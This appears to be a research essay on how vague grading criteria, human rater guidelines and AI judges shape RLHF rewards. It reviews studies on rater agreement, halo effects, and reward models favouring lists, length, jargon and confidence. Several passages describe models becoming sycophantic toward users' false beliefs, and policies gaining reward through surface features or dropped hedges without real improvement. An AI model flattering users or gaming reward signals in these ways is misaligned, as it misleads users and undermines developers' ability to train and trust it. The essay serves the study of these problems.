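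Some human ratings look like random noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found one annotator who had rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Over enough ratings, swings like these should mostly cancel. But in one set of ratings of how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Averaging wouldn't remove that difference. A consistency test also wouldn't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative, because that rater's scores would be consistent.

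Different automatic graders also appear to respond to many of the same cues. Gehrmann's (2025) survey of research on automatic scoring, *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, cites separate studies in which reward models or AI judges favoured confident-sounding answers, long answers, and style over content. A panel of AI judges may offer little protection, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave several AI judges identical criteria. Where one of them, a fast classifier called Jev, was most confident in an answer that contradicted the human labels, the other judges gave the same answer 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so 50.3% of the time.

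The argument also weakens when the cue is hard to produce. If adding the feature takes as much effort as improving quality, the feature supplies about 6% of the gain even under the vague wording, as the third row of the table shows. For example, a judge may take a correct worked example as a sign of a clear explanation, but the policy can't add one without getting the example right. It can add bullets, extra words and a confident tone without getting anything right. A developer can therefore decide which vague criteria to repair first by checking what a policy could effortlessly add to a bad answer to make it pass.

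Keeping the policy close to the starting model limits the growth of an unwanted feature such as bullets, but it also limits the improvement in quality. In the illustration, halving β halves both the rise in the feature, from 0.2 to 0.1, and the rise in quality, from 0.04 to 0.02. The feature still supplies 56% of the gain in reward. The problem disappears completely only if the starting model never varies the feature, because the covariance is then zero and training has nothing to amplify.

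Shapira and colleagues tested their account on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, agreement earned the higher average reward. They then sampled several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the selected answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. The direction of the reward bias therefore predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall, at least when selecting among finished answers.

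Their formula also implies that if the starting model's better answers happen to have more bullets, training will make bullets more common even when the judge gives them no weight, because bullets then covary with the reward. A rise in a surface feature after training is therefore a reason to look for construct-irrelevant reward, but it can also be a by-product of rewarding the right thing.

### When is a heading part of clarity?

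Headings can help a reader find the right part of a long answer, and a full explanation often needs more words than a partial one. One could therefore object that headings and length are part of the quality being graded, and that calling the reward for them irrelevant assumes without argument that they aren't.

Whether the 56% is legitimate depends on how much the developer values headings in their own right, which the arithmetic can't determine. If the developer gives headings a weight of 0.2, a policy that raises the feature by 0.2 has done what the developer wanted, and all of the 56% is legitimate. If the weight is 0.1, the ideal rise is 0.1, and the policy has added twice as many headings as it should. If the weight is zero, the added headings have no value to the developer. The scores, the judges and the policy are identical in all three cases.

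Wang and Huang compare a feature's weight in the reward with its weight in the developer's stated objective, and predict that the policy will overproduce the feature when the first is larger. For example, they count verbosity as a distortion if scores rise with length while the developer values concision. Their threshold misses some cases. Because the effort budget is fixed, effort withdrawn from unscored qualities goes to scored ones, so the policy can overproduce a scored feature even when the two weights are equal. The comparison also requires somebody to have stated the objective.

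A single weight is also too crude for most surface features, because their value depends on the answer. Headings help in a guide to filing a tax return but are out of place in a reply that names the capital of Peru. It is more useful for the criterion to describe what the feature is for. If the developer wants readers to find the step they need quickly, headings should earn credit only where they speed readers up. The developer can test that by giving readers the same answer with and without headings. A response that helps readers find the step just as quickly without headings should score just as high.

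Developers who serve different readers may still reach opposite conclusions about the same rubric and both be right. Gehrmann similarly considers reward models in general to be tied to particular applications and to the policies of the organisations that build them. But this freedom is easy to abuse, because a team that finds its model putting everything in bullets can always claim afterwards that its users like bullets. To prevent that, developers need to state the construct before they see what training has produced.

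A developer might avoid this problem by defining quality as whatever raters prefer. Any taste that raters share would then be relevant, and only their individual quirks and slips would count as error. Shapira and colleagues argue that a reward model that favours agreement may have learned its raters' preferences correctly, since people tend to prefer responses that match a user's beliefs. If the construct is what raters prefer, that reward is valid, and so is the sycophancy it produces. A developer who wants to treat sycophancy as a fault needs a construct that includes telling users when they are wrong, even if raters would rather the model didn't.

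## What do human raters reward when their guidelines are loose?

Raters learn what a developer wants mainly from written guidelines, and a few developers have published theirs. Two early sets date from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described training an assistant on human comparisons. Neither is current, but they show opposite ways of handling a word like "helpful".

### What developers told their raters

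OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on rankings by about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) includes part of the instructions raters received for the final evaluations, which defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and gave examples of each. A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task, which includes writing clearly, answering the question the user meant to ask and "not giving overly long or rambling answers". In borderline cases, raters were told to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually took priority over helpfulness in these evaluations, but for the training data OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first.

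OpenAI also replaced one vague criterion during the project. Raters had been judging whether outputs were "potentially harmful", which forced them to speculate about how somebody might use the text. The new questions were narrower, such as whether an output denigrates a protected class or contains violent content.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They wanted to test a training method, so for the most part they "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Raters talked with a model and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

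OpenAI's training raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a second group that OpenAI hadn't screened agreed on 77.3%. At Anthropic, raters agreed with the company's researchers about 63% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. These figures don't show that OpenAI's definitions raised agreement, because Anthropic compared raters with researchers rather than with one another. The answers also came from different models, and agreement falls when two answers are close in quality.

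Another result from OpenAI indicates how much raters' preferences overlap. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in those four groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the raters, possibly including a liking for some surface features.

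### Five scales instead of one verdict

Nvidia asked raters for more detail in *HelpSteer* (2023). About 200 raters scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with a description of every level. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five scales and used about 1,000 raters, with at least three scoring each answer.

A rubric can describe every level of a scale and still leave some levels vague. An answer scores 2 for complexity if people with a high-school education can probably follow its vocabulary and sentences, and a rater can more or less check that. For helpfulness, a 4 is "extremely helpful" and a 3 is "mostly helpful", so the descriptions largely repeat the word they should explain. The examples in the guidelines are more informative. In one, a model is asked to say yes or no to whether a paragraph about a song contains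 religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, and an answer in a full sentence gets 3.

The table shows how well the HelpSteer2 raters agreed and how closely each attribute followed helpfulness in both datasets. The agreement scores use a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements much more than small ones. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

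| Attribute | Agreement at first | Final agreement | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | – | – |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Part of the rise in agreement may come from better wording. Nvidia clarified edge cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation and how to score helpfulness when the user's request is unclear. But it also collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three that agreed most, dropped raters who often disagreed with others, and removed about 10% of the samples because raters still differed too much. Altogether, it discarded about half of all the ratings. Filtering out disagreement raises agreement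 under any guidelines, so the figures don't show how much the clarifications helped.

Helpfulness and correctness are barely separate in these scores, with a correlation of 0.94. A high correlation makes sense, because a wrong answer seldom helps anyone and the guidelines count missing information against correctness. But 0.94 looks slightly too high for those reasons alone. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.79, the pooling formula used for essay readers gives an average of three raters a reliability of about 0.92. Two such averages should not correlate above 0.92 unless raters' errors on the two scales are correlated. (The comparison is rough, because kappa is not quite a correlation.) A rater who overlooks a false statement will score both attributes too high, and a halo effect would also produce correlated errors.

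Verbosity was barely correlated with helpfulness in HelpSteer2, and neither was character count, at 0.08. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced these raters less than the earlier ones, but the prompts, the models and the number of raters had also changed, and answers had become three times as long. Separate scales also let them combine the ratings into one reward with whatever weights they liked. When they searched for the weights that did best on a benchmark of reward models, verbosity got a negative weight in both of their models. A developer with only a single verdict per pair can't subtract the effect of length as easily.

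### Flattery, fluff and fog

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, because correlations in ordinary data can't separate a preference for lists from a preference for the careful answers that happen to contain them. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (here, agreeing with the user and echoing their language) and vagueness. A vague answer, in their sense, touches on many points and explains none of them.

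To make a pair, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites. If they had compared the first rewrite with the original, any general polish from rewriting would have counted as an effect of the feature.

The researchers made 100 pairs of answers for each feature, and three people judged each pair. The judges chose the answer they preferred, or a tie, and explained why, but they were given no criteria. For vagueness, where the questions were technical, three of the researchers were the judges. This is a weakness because they knew what the study was testing.

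Bharadwaj and colleagues then scored the same pairs with four public reward models, all trained on a collection of preference data that includes HelpSteer2. The longer answer scored higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. In the vagueness pairs, the reward models scored the vaguer answer higher about 61% of the time, and their scores differed from the human majority's choice more than half the time. Across all five features, they differed from the majority's choice 39.4% of the time. Three AI judges asked to compare answers directly picked the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people picked it in about half.

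These gaps are probably somewhat too wide. People could declare a tie, which the study counted as not preferring the altered answer, whereas a reward model almost never gives two answers the same score. The 33.7% for length therefore doesn't mean that people preferred the shorter answer in all the other pairs.

Reward models and people both preferred lists. The models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the human majority as the standard, so by their measure the models have almost no problem with lists. But people who have no criterion and spend three or four minutes on a task may well judge by layout too. The agreement shows that the models learned the raters' taste, but the study didn't test whether the lists helped anyone follow the answer.

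### A taste that raters never had

The jargon result is stranger, because reward models favored jargon even though people mostly disliked it. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 pairs of answers from the models' training data. An answer with a list was preferred over one without 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon was preferred over one without 54.4% of the time. Technical terms often come with technical knowledge in ordinary answers, so raters who want knowledge will pick the answer with more jargon slightly more often than not. When the researchers varied only the jargon, people mostly disliked it, but the reward models had learned to favor the terms themselves.

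If that explanation is right, construct-irrelevant reward can arise without any rater relying on a surface feature. The raters want the right thing, the feature accompanies it, and the reward model can't tell the two apart because it sees only which answer won. Clearer guidelines for raters would not necessarily help. (The people who produced the training data were not the people who judged the new pairs, so a difference in taste between the two groups could also explain part of the reversal.)

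Bharadwaj and colleagues propose correcting the training data rather than the guidelines. They took pairs in which neither answer had a feature such as jargon, rewrote the losing answer to include it, and trained the reward model to keep scoring that answer lower. Favoring jargon leads to the wrong ranking on these pairs because only the worse answer contains it. With 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Training one model against length, jargon and vagueness together reduced its preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human figure, and lowered its performance on a general benchmark by about 0.9%.

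Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so the extra pairs made them favour both too little. The method trains a model to penalise a feature wherever it appears, even if the feature is appropriate in some answers. The study also did not train a policy on the corrected rewards, so it doesn't show how much the answers themselves would have improved.

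### Confidence and eloquence

Raters can misjudge even a fairly clear criterion. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity and had people mark the errors. An assertive tone distorted the error marks, and people also preferred the more assertive answers. Loose wording is an unlikely cause, because whether a statement is false is not a vague question. The trainee teachers likewise misapplied a clear criterion when spelling mistakes affected their grades for content.

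Hosking and colleagues also found that overall preference scores give too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency, a problem Messick calls construct underrepresentation. This makes raters' preference for confidence more damaging, because a policy that sounds confident gains reward and loses little for being wrong. The researchers had preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models disproportionately more assertive.

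In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined what a reward model learned from 160,800 pairs of answers in Anthropic's loosely guided comparisons, which had since become public. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were targets. They called the other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, "spoiler" features, which nobody intended the model to learn. They then estimated how many points of reward went with each feature when the others were held fixed, both for the reward model trained on these comparisons and for an earlier version from before that training.

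The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 points before training on Anthropic's data to 0.81 afterwards, while the reward for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. The reward for eloquence therefore came from somewhere else, and data from raters with almost no instructions reduced it. Some of the remaining 0.81 may be deserved, since a yes-or-no label for "helpful" can't show that one helpful answer is better than another.

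After training, the reward model still disagreed with the human choice on 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo tended to disagree with the raters on the same pairs. It agreed with them on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed both times. Revel and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to ambiguous entries in the data. Because the guidelines don't define "helpful", nobody can use them to prove that either the raters or the models were wrong.

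Surface features often seem to matter very little in ordinary comparisons. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that length, sentiment and politeness are each only weakly linked to people's choices. Even a weak link can be a problem, though, because training can amplify it.

### Is the wording to blame?

To show that loose wording causes a bias, an experimenter would give comparable raters the same answers under a loose guideline and a tight one, then compare how much credit they give the surface feature. None of the studies above did this. They show that raters or reward models credit lists, confidence, jargon or eloquence, but they don't establish the cause.

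*Safe RLHF* (2023) compared asking crowdworkers for a single overall preference between two answers with asking them to judge helpfulness and safety separately. Agreement between raters was 61.65% for the overall preference, 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Raters also agreed more with the researchers when they judged the two qualities separately. Changing the question therefore changed the ratings, but mainly by removing disagreement about how to weigh safety against helpfulness, which the overall question had left to raters. "Helpful" was as vague as before, and higher agreement alone can't show that raters stopped rewarding surface features.

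Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the exact effect of different instructions on raters' data needed more study. In 2026 the philosopher Steve Coyne still listed the influence of instructions on raters as an open question.

### What is a rating supposed to be?

How tight a guideline should be depends partly on what raters have to contribute. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings don't reflect a stable preference. In one dataset they found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical reply at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the content gave the rater nothing to have a preference about, as with a routine greeting. Another 14 were preferences the rater had made up on the spot. One person gave a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed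 balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like task mistakes, and one like a real but unsettled view. The sample is small, includes only inconsistent ratings and depends on the researchers' reading of each case, so it can't show how common each type is.

The types still call for different guidelines. If raters build a judgement from whatever comes to mind, a guideline can determine what that is. The criterion "Takes a position when the user asks for one" would probably have brought the two Kanye ratings closer together. For a greeting, a tighter criterion might produce consistent ratings that don't reflect any preference, so it would be better to let raters skip the item. Where people hold stable but different views, a strict definition hides the disagreement.

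*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that the circumstances of paid annotation also systematically change what raters reward. If so, raters in different workplaces could reward different things under the same guideline.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, approaches the matter from the developer's side and asks why a developer should listen to raters in the first place. Coyne distinguishes three answers:

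- Raters extend the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. Guidelines should then be as explicit as possible, and designers may overrule any rating they think wrong.
- Raters supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Guidelines should make the question clear but leave the answer open, and for community beliefs a developer shouldn't expect raters to agree.
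- Raters have authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public. A designer who narrows the question too far takes the decision back.

Coyne warns that if guidelines don't settle which of these roles applies, raters will pursue different ones and the data will be a "fragmented hodgepodge". One example is OpenAI's request that outputs be helpful, truthful and harmless, which doesn't specify whose idea of harm counts. The criticism is a little unfair to the rest of those instructions, since a rater who reads that answers shouldn't ramble knows what OpenAI wants. But under the rule for borderline cases, which is to pick the answer you would rather receive, raters judge by their own tastes as customers instead of on OpenAI's behalf.

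On matters of style, Coyne favours having raters extend the designers' judgement, because no fact settles whether a model should sound excited or neutral and the model is the company's product. Whether a response is "well organised" is largely a matter of style. A developer who accepts this argument therefore has little reason to leave the phrase undefined, since it wants raters to apply the designers' idea of organisation rather than their own.

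### Why leave raters any room?

Bai and colleagues kept their guidelines loose partly because they expected human feedback to be most useful for judgements that people make easily by intuition but struggle to turn into explicit rules. A rater can notice that a reply to a grieving user is cold, or that a clever answer misses the point of the question, without a criterion for either. A guideline that lists only what its author thought of will leave such things out, and raters who follow it closely will stop taking them into account. Tighter wording can therefore reduce construct-irrelevant variance while increasing construct underrepresentation.

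The results of *SEAL* support this argument. Raters with no definition of "harmless" still produced data from which a reward model learned to reward harmless answers and to reward eloquence less. Bai and colleagues also hoped that, through the "wisdom of the crowd", a large and varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller set with more checking. Combining many judgements cancels out individual quirks but not shared tastes, and the *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* experiment suggests that many people share a taste for lists.

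A developer can let raters judge content freely and still give them explicit rules about the few features that a policy can easily add. OpenAI's sentence about rambling answers was one such rule among much looser advice, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure whether it changed raters' choices.

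## Do AI judges apply the criterion they are given?

A researcher can test whether an AI judge applies its criterion by showing it the same answer under two different criteria, or two versions of an answer under the same criterion. This is difficult with people because they remember the first attempt, which an AI judge does not. If the judge applies the criterion, its verdict should change when the criterion's meaning changes or when the answer changes in the relevant respect, and otherwise stay the same. Most of these experiments use fairly clear criteria, because the researcher has to know which verdict is right, so they provide less direct evidence about vague ones.

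### Five criteria and a verdict

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. An AI judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. They had the judge compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge then considered how much each criterion should count for the task and gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale.

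To find out how much of the verdict the criteria explained, the researchers fitted a regression:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ · correctness + b₂ · completeness + … + b₅ · style + error

The regression finds the weights b that best predict the verdicts from the criterion scores. The variance left in the error term is unexplained. Feuer and colleagues also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, which explained only slightly more. The table shows the unexplained variance from the better of the two versions.

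| Judge | Variance in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their own rubric. But some of the unexplained variance may come from judges following their instructions, which told them to weigh the criteria differently for different tasks. A regression with one set of weights can't reproduce that. A judge that counted only correctness for algebra and only style for poems would look inconsistent even if it never made a mistake. Still, this is unlikely to account for 90% of the variance.

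A low figure doesn't prove that a judge is good, either. A judge that formed a single impression of each answer and copied it into all six scores would leave nothing unexplained, even though it ignored every criterion. Feuer and colleagues therefore combine other statistics into a separate index of validity. One is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a judge scores across questions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that a judge with a higher alpha isn't necessarily more accurate, because clustered errors can raise alpha.

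### Is it a halo?

Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. Correlations this high suggest the halo effect that Thorndike found in officers' ratings. The judges had instructions not to mix criteria, so if this was a halo effect, they were misapplying a clear rule.

Two features of the experiment would raise the correlations even without a halo effect. First, the models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and an answer from OPT-125M is likely to be wrong, incomplete and badly written all at once. Second, the instructions to judges linked two criteria because they included the statement that "short answers typically score higher" on both correctness and conciseness.

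When judges scored one criterion at a time, the scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the models hardly changed. So scoring all the criteria in one reply can't be the main reason the models rank so similarly across criteria. The models may really differ enough to rank similarly on every criterion, or a judge may form a general impression of an answer even when scoring only one criterion.

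All four judges are now old. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 judges, most of them newer, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on its five official criteria. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to estimate each essay's expected score from its quality, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of the criterion. The scores showed a halo effect, in which a judge that scored an essay higher than expected on one criterion tended to do the same on the others.

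The raw correlations between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. The correlations between deviations averaged 0.26, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest at 0.15, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.22, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite highest at 0.49. Much of the raw correlation therefore came from the essays themselves.

Sunkavalli found that the median judge had less halo than either of two human raters when they all scored the same English essays on the same traits. The median judge's halo was 0.19 on one set of essays, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the human raters, and 0.37 on another set, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison had suggested that judges had as much halo as trained human raters, or more, but it compared judges of Brazilian essays with people who had scored English ones. Sunkavalli ran the same-essay check only after seeing that first result and regards the question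 as open. In a test of six cheaper judges, scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16.

The judges differed much more in strictness. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge's average was 219 points above the strictest's, although all 12 judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56). Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. On the English essays, the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%, perhaps because the humans shared conventions that the rubric doesn't spell out.

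If a single judge supplies all the rewards, a constant difference in strictness disappears when GRPO compares each response with its group's average, unless the judge marks criteria as met or unmet. In that case, a strict judge may fail all 16 responses in a group on "well organised" and a lenient one may pass them all. Either way, the criterion contributes nothing to training on that prompt.

### Reversing the criterion

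In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by clinicians. For each conversation, they reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the answer unchanged, so the judge's verdict should have flipped between "met" and "not met". The judge changed its verdict for only 16.8% of answers written by the model Gemma and 32.2% of those written by the model Llama.

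The judge apparently defaulted to marking criteria as not met. It marked both the original and the reversed criterion as not met for 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of Llama's, and it almost never marked both as met. It may have been right to reject both in some cases. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to advise seeing a doctor today and the reversed version requires it to advise against seeing one, an answer that only lists symptoms meets neither. Another language model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria. The researchers checked them by hand, but a criterion can mean the opposite of the original without being its strict negation.

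A companion test avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed. Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. Across 493 such pairs, the judge classified both answers correctly in 37.7%, reversed them in 17.8% and gave both the same verdict in 44.4%. A judge that flipped a coin for each answer would score 25%, 25% and 50%. Some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, but the judge was clearly poor at this task.

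Bagaria and colleagues' judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and small models can be far worse than larger ones at applying a rubric. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three judges the same six criteria for 80 chatbot conversations. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 60.4% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 51.0%. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of Qwen2.5-7B, matched it 19.4% of the time, no better than chance given the mix of labels. The reversal result is therefore a reason for caution about using small judges to supply rewards, but it is little evidence about strong ones.

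*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audits stronger judges with a milder change. It kept the description of every score level but reversed the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and then converted the new scores back to the original scale. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same rating either way.

Judges don't always repeat their own scores on an unchanged rubric, so Kim and colleagues also ran the original rubric twice and used the agreement between those runs as a baseline. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time with the original rubric and 80.8% with the numbers reversed, a drop of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 dropped 4.3 points, from 86.2% to 81.9%. Without the baseline, the two judges would have looked about equally reliable.

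Agreement fell in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and by more than two points in 30 of them. GPT-5.4's losses ranged from zero to 15.5 points, with the largest on a ten-point scale, where exact matches are rarer. The renumbered rubric clearly defines each number, so the judges misapplied the rule they were given. Newer and larger models still make these errors, though much less often than the 7B judge failed.

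### Changing the answer

A judge can also fail by keeping the same verdict when it should change. Researchers usually test whether irrelevant changes, such as new formatting, affect the verdict, but a judge that always gave the same score would pass every such test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests whether relevant changes affect the verdict.

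The researchers' main criterion was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They made small edits that caused claims to overreach. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made a claim more certain by removing a hedge or adding a word like "substantially". Three people who didn't know which version had been edited judged whether the edited claim said too much. They agreed with one another on about 89% of the pairs, so the criterion was reasonably clear to human readers.

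Seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. They changed it after 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "all" for "some", 23.5% of those that added an intensifier and 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. These rates depend partly on the cut-off between verdicts. The researchers asked each judge for a graded score and set the cut-off strictly enough to keep verdict changes after irrelevant edits rare, so a score could move in the right direction without crossing it. The cut-off doesn't explain why all seven judges missed added certainty more often than added scope.

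Human raters sometimes prefer a confident tone, whereas the AI judges in this experiment often failed to notice unwarranted confidence, even when the criterion was about overclaiming. A policy trained on their verdicts could drop most of its hedges without losing reward on that criterion, and would gain reward wherever another criterion favoured a confident style.

AI judges may have a similar problem with length. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main test, with 100 conversations, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the answers labelled as too brief but only 14% of those labelled as too verbose. A language model produced both the conversations and the labels, so the figures are rough. If they hold up, even an explicit length criterion would do little to reduce padding.

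### A standard that people don't share

Agreement between judges is often taken as a sign that their scores are sound. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared it with agreement between people and with agreement between judges and people. They used 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Three people and five judges, among them GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, had scored every answer on three criteria:

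- Task quality: does the answer satisfy the constraints of the task? The researchers class this as objective because it can be verified.
- Linguistic acceptability: would a native speaker find the language grammatical and natural?
- Hallucinations: does the answer contain unsupported content?

The researchers class the last two as subjective. The table gives the average correlation between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people.

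| Criterion | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person as share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

On the two subjective criteria, judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but much less with people. If judges and people followed the same standard with the same amount of random error, the three correlations in each row would be about equal.

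People also agreed less on the subjective criteria, and one might suspect that their random errors alone pulled down the judge–person figures. A standard correction removes the effect of such errors by dividing the judge–person correlation by the square root of the product of the other two. For linguistic acceptability this gives

0.207 / √(0.356 × 0.357) = 0.58

The result estimates how closely the judges' common standard follows the people's common standard, provided the remaining errors are independent. It is 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. Squaring the result gives the shared variance, which is about a third for linguistic acceptability, 45% for hallucinations and 70% for task quality. Noise in the human judgments therefore does not fully explain the difference between the criteria.

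Averaging more AI judges improves agreement with human raters only up to a point. On task quality, the average of all five judges correlated at about 0.63 with the mean of two people, compared with 0.55 for a third person. On linguistic acceptability, the five judges reached 0.38 and the third person 0.43. (These correlations are the cosines of the angles Mukherjee and colleagues report.) They estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40 on acceptability. That is close to the third person's 0.43, so a panel of judges could nearly replace one human rater on this criterion, though it would keep any bias the judges share.

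This is the most direct evidence that judges share a standard of their own where criteria are subjective, but only one criterion was verifiable, and the gap varied by language from large in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu. A subjective criterion is also not necessarily vague. Whether an answer contains unsupported content is a fairly definite question, and raters may disagree about it because they don't know the facts. Linguistic acceptability is a better example of a vague criterion, since "natural" has no clear boundary, but judges may also do badly on it because they know these languages less well than native speakers do.

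The study doesn't establish that the judges' common standard consists of surface features. In examples from a second set of answers, about community health, judges looked for medical completeness, while people gave weight to whether care was affordable and the answer was reassuring. Medical completeness is a real quality, though not the one these people cared about most. Human judgements aren't a perfect standard, either. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor given only surface form could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. A judge can therefore match people partly by favouring the same surface features.

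### Vague criteria or fallible judges?

Two further comparisons agree with the Indian-language study. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark AI-written research reports against 931 criteria. The two judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about enumeration or depth. In the renumbering audit, six of the seven judges were most affected on coherence or relevance and least affected on consistency, which is whether a summary's claims follow from the source text. Kim and colleagues suggest that criteria are more reliable when a judge can check them against something outside itself.

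They call this a hypothesis, and their own results include exceptions. GPT-5.4 was most affected on consistency. On another benchmark, safety was the second most affected category, although its criteria are relatively explicit. Disagreement between judges also isn't evidence of a shared bias.

In all three comparisons, the looser criteria also concern qualities that are harder to judge. Deciding whether a report analyses its sources critically takes more skill than counting them, however carefully the criterion is worded. Kim and colleagues point out that separating wording from difficulty would require rewriting a criterion while keeping the answers and the intended quality the same. Without such an experiment, the evidence supports a link between subjective criteria and a standard peculiar to judges, but it can't show how much of that link comes from vague wording.

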